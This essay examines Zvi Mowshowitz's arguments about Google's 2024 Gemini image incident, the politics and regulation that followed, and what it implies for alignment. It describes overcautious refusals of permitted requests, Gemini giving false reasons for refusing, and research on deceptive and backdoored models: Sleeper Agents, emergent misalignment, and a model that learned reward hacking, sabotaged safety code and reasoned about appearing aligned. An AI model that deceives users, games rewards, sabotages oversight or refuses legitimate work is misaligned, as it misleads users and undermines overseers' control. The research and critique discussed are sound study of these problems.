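Mowshowitz proposed treating AI more like a search engine. People should mostly get what they ask for, except where it would help them harm others, such as by building a biological weapon, hacking a website or making a deepfake. If a user asks for an answer from a particular point of view, the model should give one. He didn't want companies to sort people into political bubbles, but he didn't think it was their place to stop someone from choosing one.

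Mowshowitz guessed that Google was stricter with Gemini than with its search engine because it would be blamed more for what Gemini wrote. People who search for something vile and find it have only themselves to blame, but when a chatbot writes the same thing, it looks like Google's own statement.

That difference may also matter in court. Casey Newton pointed out in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini’s people pictures* that Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what other people post, probably does not cover chatbots. The comparison with search also doesn't help much with the question about Hitler, because a search engine can return ten pages that disagree, while a chatbot has to write one reply.

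The remedy relates to the first of Mowshowitz's five reasons for caring about the incident, that needless refusals drive users to reckless companies. He compared such refusals to prohibition. He thought the image generator Midjourney was making a reasonable attempt at a compromise, because it gave users most of what they wanted while trying to refuse pornography and extreme violence.

Newton independently made the same argument, citing Gab, a right-wing social network that had launched 91 chatbots in a month, with explicit instructions to deny the Holocaust and call climate change a scam. The example shows that reckless alternatives existed, but neither writer gave figures on how many people had left a careful chatbot for one, or explained why they had, so the argument is plausible but untested.

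### Did the incident turn people against AI rules?

Mowshowitz's third reason was that he feared "woke" failures would discredit every limit on AI, including those on deepfakes. So far he had seen only one person lump these limits together. But he thought AI had been very lucky to avoid a partisan divide, and that this might not last.

Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, was more hopeful, telling The Guardian that the episode should help to turn the safety debate towards immediate harms such as deepfakes and away from existential threats. Her view assumes that one group of risks can gain attention at the other's expense. Mowshowitz expected efforts against both to suffer, because a public that had stopped trusting AI safety measures would not distinguish sensible ones from silly ones.

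Politicians took an interest at once. House Republicans shared the New York Post's front page on Gemini with the caption "Joe Biden's America". On 28 February 2024, Montana's attorney general wrote to Google that its actions with Gemini appeared to implicate the state's consumer protection and human rights laws (Montana Department of Justice, 2024). A reader commenting on the Substack edition of Mowshowitz's blog warned that a Justice Department under Donald Trump might go after Google. Mowshowitz agreed that Google was adding to that risk.

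The pictures later came up in a presidential order on government purchasing. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which criticizes "one major AI model" for changing the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. The order does not name the model, but TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* identifies Google's Gemini as one of the models the order refers to.

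The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents, so the order most clearly restricts hidden slants, such as the diversity instruction that Gemini apparently had. It does not regulate the private market, and states that government should be hesitant to do so.

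In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Russell Vought (2025) explained how agencies should apply the order and gave them until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. An agency that wants more than the minimum paperwork can ask a company for the results of its bias tests, such as tests using pairs of prompts on political topics. Agencies need to follow the guidance for image generators only where practicable, although the order's first example involved pictures. The Department of Energy (2026) issued its own instructions under the same title in May.

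The order gave companies a commercial reason to publish such tests. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic promoted its neutrality just as the administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". But the government relies heavily on the companies' own results. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) criticised the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for asking agencies to change existing contracts only where practicable. Hickok also objected that agencies were still using Grok, although campaigners, including her own organisation, had sent the White House examples of it repeating conspiracy theories.

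The order partly confirms Mowshowitz's fear, because in it a president used Gemini's pictures as evidence against "woke" AI seventeen months after the incident. But it removes no limits on deepfakes or dangerous weapons, and it adds a new restriction.

Voters have not turned against AI rules in general either. In a survey of 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* found that 65% thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The Republican majority could be a sampling error, but Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found a larger one in October, when 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats wanted more regulation.

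The parties do differ on whom they trust. The Annenberg survey asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Trump. On AI regulation, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest for any issue in the survey. In a September New York Times/Siena poll, voters as a whole trusted Republicans slightly more than Democrats to handle AI (Rothschild, 2026, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*).

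Republicans and Democrats have also divided over the AI companies themselves, with Republicans the more favourable despite the "woke" chatbots. The Washington Times (2026) reported from an Axios Harris poll that the two parties viewed AI companies about equally in 2024. By May 2026, Republicans had grown more favourable, while Democrats had almost no favourable view of them left.

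## What the posts concluded about alignment and deception

Two of Mowshowitz's five reasons concern AI more powerful than Gemini. He argued that if a cautious company could release a leading model that failed on ordinary requests, nobody should count on companies to handle harder problems well. He also argued that training a model to mislead users will produce more deception than the company wanted.

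### The argument from an obvious failure

The first of these arguments can be set out in steps:

1. Gemini Ultra was one of the most capable models of its day, and it failed on simple requests that involved no trickery.
2. Google was known for holding products back until they were ready, yet it released this one.
3. If Google did not intend the results, its methods for controlling and testing the model failed.
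4. If Google did intend them, the people who chose the model's aims chose badly, and knowing how to carry out those aims did not help.
5. Either way, a plan for safe AI that relies on companies behaving sensibly is unsafe.

Mowshowitz thought the results were at least partly unintended. He suspected that the team's goals differed from what was good for Google's users and shareholders, but also that the team had not achieved those goals. He partly blamed the method, in which developers take a model that is biased one way and push it the other way, hoping the two biases will cancel out. He thought this left them with a muddle that they would be unwise to release, while under heavy pressure to release it. He agreed with the journalist Matthew Yglesias that Google was in a rush, and thought people should be more scared because a traditionally cautious company had done this.

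Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, made a similar argument in a thread on X that Mowshowitz discussed in his second post. Wong assumed that Google had never meant to depict a diverse set of people in Nazi uniforms, and argued that the problem was therefore much bigger than wokeness, because well-meant rules had produced unforeseen results. According to Benzinga's *Google's Gemini Debacle Is Bigger Than 'Woke' Squabbles, Former Reddit CEO Says*, he compared Gemini to the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which obey their Three Laws and still do frightening things.

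Comparing Gemini to Asimov's robots is generous to Google. Asimov's robots reason their way to conclusions that surprise their makers, but a rule that varies the ethnicity of everyone in every picture will obviously apply to pictures of Nazis too. A single test request could have revealed the problem. The pictures are therefore weak evidence that AI is hard to predict, though they do better at showing that a large company can miss an easy check.

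The incident still supports much of Mowshowitz's conclusion. It can't show how often companies make such mistakes, but it casts doubt on any plan that works only if they never make one. His argument is weakest where it moves from embarrassing pictures to dangerous systems, because companies may take more care when lives are at stake. Mowshowitz expected the same haste and internal politics to affect that work too. He called the incident the best kind of disaster because nobody was hurt and the fault was obvious, and he warned that the next one might be more harmful.

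### Did Google mean to do it?

Raghavan wrote in Google's apology that "this wasn't what we intended", and Brin said the same about the text model's leftward lean. Both had an interest in calling it an accident.

Mowshowitz thought a strong counterargument was that the pictures were easy to predict. If a company tells its system to add diversity to every request, whether or not it makes sense, someone should realise what will happen.

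Mike Solana, who writes for the technology publication Pirate Wires, found more direct evidence by talking to Google employees. He reports in *Google's Culture of Fear* that people close to the project said the team had been warned about "overdiversification" before the launch and understood that its machinery for adding diversity was making the results of harmless requests much worse. One of them estimated that this machinery took up half of their engineering hours.

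Solana's sources are unnamed, and his article is openly hostile to Google's diversity programmes. If the sources are right, Google cannot claim it didn't know about the fault. But a team can launch despite a warning because it thinks a fault is minor, which doesn't mean it wanted the fault. Solana also reported that nobody he spoke to could name who was responsible.

Block and Reingold (2024), in *Google’s Woke AI Wasn’t a Mistake. We Know. We Were There*, interviewed former employees who blamed a culture that put diversity ahead of good products. The most prominent of them, Shaun Maguire, had left Google's investment arm in 2019, and a spokesperson for that firm called his claims about it baseless. He did not work on Gemini, and his account describes the company's culture several years earlier.

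In *AI #53*, Mowshowitz wrote that if the comments had a theme, it was that people thought Google had done all this on purpose. One reader he quoted there had a different explanation, that the managers who decide when to release a product at big companies have little idea how it works. They can only demand changes or approve the release, the reader wrote, and at Google waiting too long can end a career. A commenter on Mowshowitz's Substack suggested laziness, with an engineer adding a crude instruction to get the product through its tests rather than working over the weekend.

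Mowshowitz assumed that Google had not fully realised what Gemini would draw or how disgraceful it would look, and that internal politics had made things worse. He did not claim to know how much each factor contributed, but thought that no combination of them would be comforting. This explanation fits the evidence better than a deliberate plan does, because Google gained nothing obvious from the pictures and withdrew them within two days of the outcry.

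### Objections

Raghavan stressed that the Gemini app is separate from Google's underlying AI models. If an extra step that rewrote requests caused the strange pictures, the fault lay in the product built around Gemini Ultra, and Mowshowitz was wrong to present it as a misaligned frontier model. This objection is largely right for the pictures but less convincing for the written answers, which came from the language model itself, though hidden instructions may have shaped those too. Albergotti (2024), in *Google's AI problems expose deeper industry dilemma*, argued that models are so large and complex that it is extremely difficult to control their output precisely. The distinction does not excuse Google's testing, because people have little reason to trust a company's checks on a model that nobody fully understands if it fails to check the effects of a rule it wrote in plain English.

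Others objected that the faults were easy to fix. Mowshowitz agreed that these ones were, and noted that Google had improved some within days. But he argued that an alignment method has to work as people actually implement it. A good solution doesn't help if nobody tries it, whether because nobody has noticed the problem or because a deadline is near. The history of the image feature supports him. He thought he and one engineer could build a mostly reliable fix in a day, but Google took six months to bring back pictures of people.

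Another objection is that Gemini's failure was one of AI ethics and has nothing to do with existential safety. Mowshowitz thought it terrible that people confused the two fields, and he thought both included excellent work. In his view, the people behind Gemini had either done the ethics job badly or done a different job. But his argument depends only on the same companies being in charge of preventing both kinds of harm, with similar tools and under similar pressure, and not on the harms being alike.

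Mowshowitz worried that Google had mixed them up. Google DeepMind had just introduced Anca Dragan as its head of AI safety and alignment, and after hearing her first talk in the role he doubted that she understood the dangers ahead. That was a harsh judgment to base on a talk and a look at her Twitter account. Dragan had spent years at the University of California, Berkeley, studying how robots can work out what people want, which is close to the centre of the alignment problem.

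A commenter on LessWrong argued that Google's choice had been rational, because someone was bound to complain about Gemini whatever it did. Complaints about dangerous advice or repeated stereotypes would lead to calls for regulation. If Gemini was too "woke", there would be a row, Google would quietly fix the problem in a couple of weeks, and no serious policymaker would want to regulate. Google could even cite the row later when someone proposed rules against biased AI.

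This may well explain why Google worried more about one kind of mistake than the other. It was a poor forecast, since the repair took months and a presidential order later mentioned the pictures. It also does little to answer Mowshowitz. If a company finds it profitable to release a model that treats its users badly, its interests differ from theirs, which is the possibility he raises in his fourth step.

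### Aligned to whom?

Another Substack commenter called the incident "perfect AI alignment" because Google's engineers told the system to add minority groups and it did. On this view, only the public's reaction was unexpected.

Whether that is right depends on whose intention counts. Gemini may have followed its instructions literally, but Google says it did not want the resulting pictures, and the users who asked for Vikings certainly didn't. Mowshowitz anticipated this, writing that knowing how to align a system will not save anyone from what comes next if its developers choose foolish aims.

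A LessWrong commenter complained that people who work on alignment keep dismissing the question "Aligned to whom?". Another replied that the task is to build powerful AI in a way that makes building it turn out to be good, and that "Aligned to whom?" is only one of many questions. The first commenter asked whom it would be good for. A further reply pointed out that the question seems to imply that an AI must be aligned to somebody, which makes it easy to forget that it might serve only its own aims.

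Mowshowitz thought chatbots should serve the user, except where a request would harm others. That rule settles the case of the white veterinarian but leaves open what counts as harm, and Gemini had refused requests for pictures of white people on the grounds that they were harmful. Brin raised the same difficulty when he said, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, that people disagree about what is misinformation. Someone still has to decide such questions, and users can judge the decisions only if they know what they were.

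### Publishing the instructions

In his first post, Mowshowitz discussed a proposal for more openness from someone who generally wanted AI to move faster. He half-jokingly suggested a trade. Developers would agree not to release the weights (the learned numbers needed to run a copy) of sufficiently powerful future models. In exchange, companies above a certain size would have to publish their custom instructions, prompt engineering and filters, probably with exceptions for confidential information.

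Nobody made that bargain, but some companies have since published a lot voluntarily. In May 2024, OpenAI released the first version of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, OpenAI put a later version in the public domain and reported early results on how well its models followed the spec. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes the spec as a formal framework for model behaviour and argues that the public needs a clear one.

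A public statement of how Gemini was meant to behave would have shortened the argument about it. If Google had published a rule that users who name a race should get what they ask for, everyone would have known that the refusals were a mistake. If it had published the opposite rule, people could have objected before the launch. But such a statement does not reveal every hidden instruction in a product, and a hidden instruction apparently caused much of the trouble with the pictures.

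xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has published instructions of that kind. On 14 May 2025 its chatbot, Grok, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI explained that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, directing it to give a particular answer on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. In his post *Regarding South Africa*, Mowshowitz was suspicious. An unauthorised change had already served a political cause important to Musk once before, and he thought a second one looked rather worse than a coincidence.

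On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed outdated code, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok imitate the posts it was answering, even extremist ones. The code had added old instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI had by then published its prompts, which did not prevent the failure but helped outsiders check the company's explanation. They could see a recent instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and they could see xAI remove it.

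xAI said that the July fault was independent of the underlying language model, much as Google had distinguished its app from its models. The politics of the two chatbots were opposite, yet in both cases a few sentences of instruction apparently did much of the damage, and the company noticed only after the public did. This supports Mowshowitz's view that the main lesson was about control. It also weakens any explanation that relies only on Google's progressive culture.

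### Teaching a model to mislead

Mowshowitz's fifth reason draws on *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues found that deceptive behaviour trained into a model can survive the usual safety training. Mowshowitz described Gemini as effectively a kind of deceptive sleeper agent. He argued that in both cases developers had taught a model to respond to certain requests in a way the user did not want, and to treat doing so as its goal.

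Mowshowitz gave examples of Gemini misleading people. It refused to draw a white drill rapper, saying that the music has its roots in specific communities, but it drew a female drill rapper with a gun. Mowshowitz called the explanation a lie because he thought Gemini would have refused to draw a white person whatever the music's origins. The reported hidden instruction told Gemini to keep its guidelines secret, and part of it was worded as if the user were speaking, asking Gemini to add ethnic terms "if I forgot to do so". Mowshowitz relayed a remark by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, that this deceived Gemini as well as the user, and in a way that Gemini could notice.

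Mowshowitz thought companies could not avoid training models to deceive. Models learn from human writing, which is full of deception, and the people who rate their answers will reward some forms of it, such as flattering or tactful untruths. He also agreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, that a dangerous AI would work out how to deceive without being taught. He therefore claimed only that Google, with Gemini, was making an existing problem worse and speeding it up.

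Mowshowitz's own reading of *Sleeper Agents* weakens the comparison with Gemini. He noticed that the broader deception in the paper seemed unrelated to the bad behaviour the researchers had deliberately trained. He thought it came from giving the model a goal and perhaps from having it reason in writing before it answered. He did not show that Google had done either of these things when it made Gemini draw a wider range of people.

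### Trained or only told?

If Google only instructed Gemini to change requests without telling users, the model's weights stayed the same and it learned nothing lasting. Mowshowitz's fear properly applies to training a model to do this.

The accounts differ on whether Google caused the behavior through prompting or training. The reported instruction suggests prompting, while Raghavan wrote of "tuning", which could mean either. In *Preventing Woke AI*, the White House's 2025 purchasing order, President Trump stated that the model behind the pictures was trained to put diversity ahead of accuracy, but the order cites no evidence for this.

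Solana gives the most detailed account:

1. Gemini recognised a request for a picture and passed it to a smaller language model, whose only job was to rewrite requests.
2. Google had fine-tuned this smaller model on examples written by a third model, which worked from several pages of diversity guidelines.
3. The smaller model turned, say, "an auto mechanic" into several mechanics of stated races and sexes.
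4. The image model checked these descriptions against safety rules, drew the pictures and checked them again.

The fine-tuning method was LoRA, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. If Solana's sources are right, Google trained a model to make the changes, but it was separate from the model that talked to users. The rewriter learned to add words to descriptions and never had to tell anyone a falsehood. Users found a way to see its additions. When they asked for a medieval English king "with a sign that says", the added words could appear on the sign.

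The false reasons Gemini gave for refusing requests are a better candidate for trained deception, because they came from the chat model and companies commonly use fine-tuning to teach models when to refuse. But Gemini may have produced a plausible explanation without any record of the real reason. Such an explanation misleads the user just as much, but the model learns to mislead from it only if training rewards it.

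### Does bad behaviour spread?

Experiments since 2024 show that training a model to behave badly in one narrow area can make it misbehave in others. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none.

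The researchers also trained a model on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for the code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. The broad misalignment apparently came from the model learning that it was secretly working against its user, rather than from the insecure code itself.

Anthropic found something similar in a more realistic setting in November 2025. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, its researchers told a model how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. When asked to help with code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it reasoned privately about how to appear aligned in half of its responses. Ordinary safety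 training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked on tasks as an agent.

Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable reduced its broader misbehaviour by 75–90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. As in Betley's experiment, the effect depended on what the behaviour seemed to mean.

The two experiments support Mowshowitz's prediction, but only under certain conditions. A model that learns to rewrite picture requests as an approved part of its job may learn nothing worse, but one that learns to hide those changes from users, or to invent excuses for refusing requests, is closer to the model that secretly wrote insecure code. Even then, Gemini's pictures were a much milder harm than a security hole, and neither experiment tested anything so mild.

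Good behaviour can also spread. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This nearly eliminated the models' own misbehaviour in a test that put them in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training instead on cases that closely resembled the test improved the models' behaviour on the test but not in separate audits.

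Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Mowshowitz was therefore too confident when he wrote that trained deception would not stay where a company wanted it. It spreads in some cases but not others, and developers cannot yet reliably predict which. Finding out what happened in Gemini's case would require comparing two copies of the model that only Google could make, one trained with the hidden changes and invented excuses and one trained without them.
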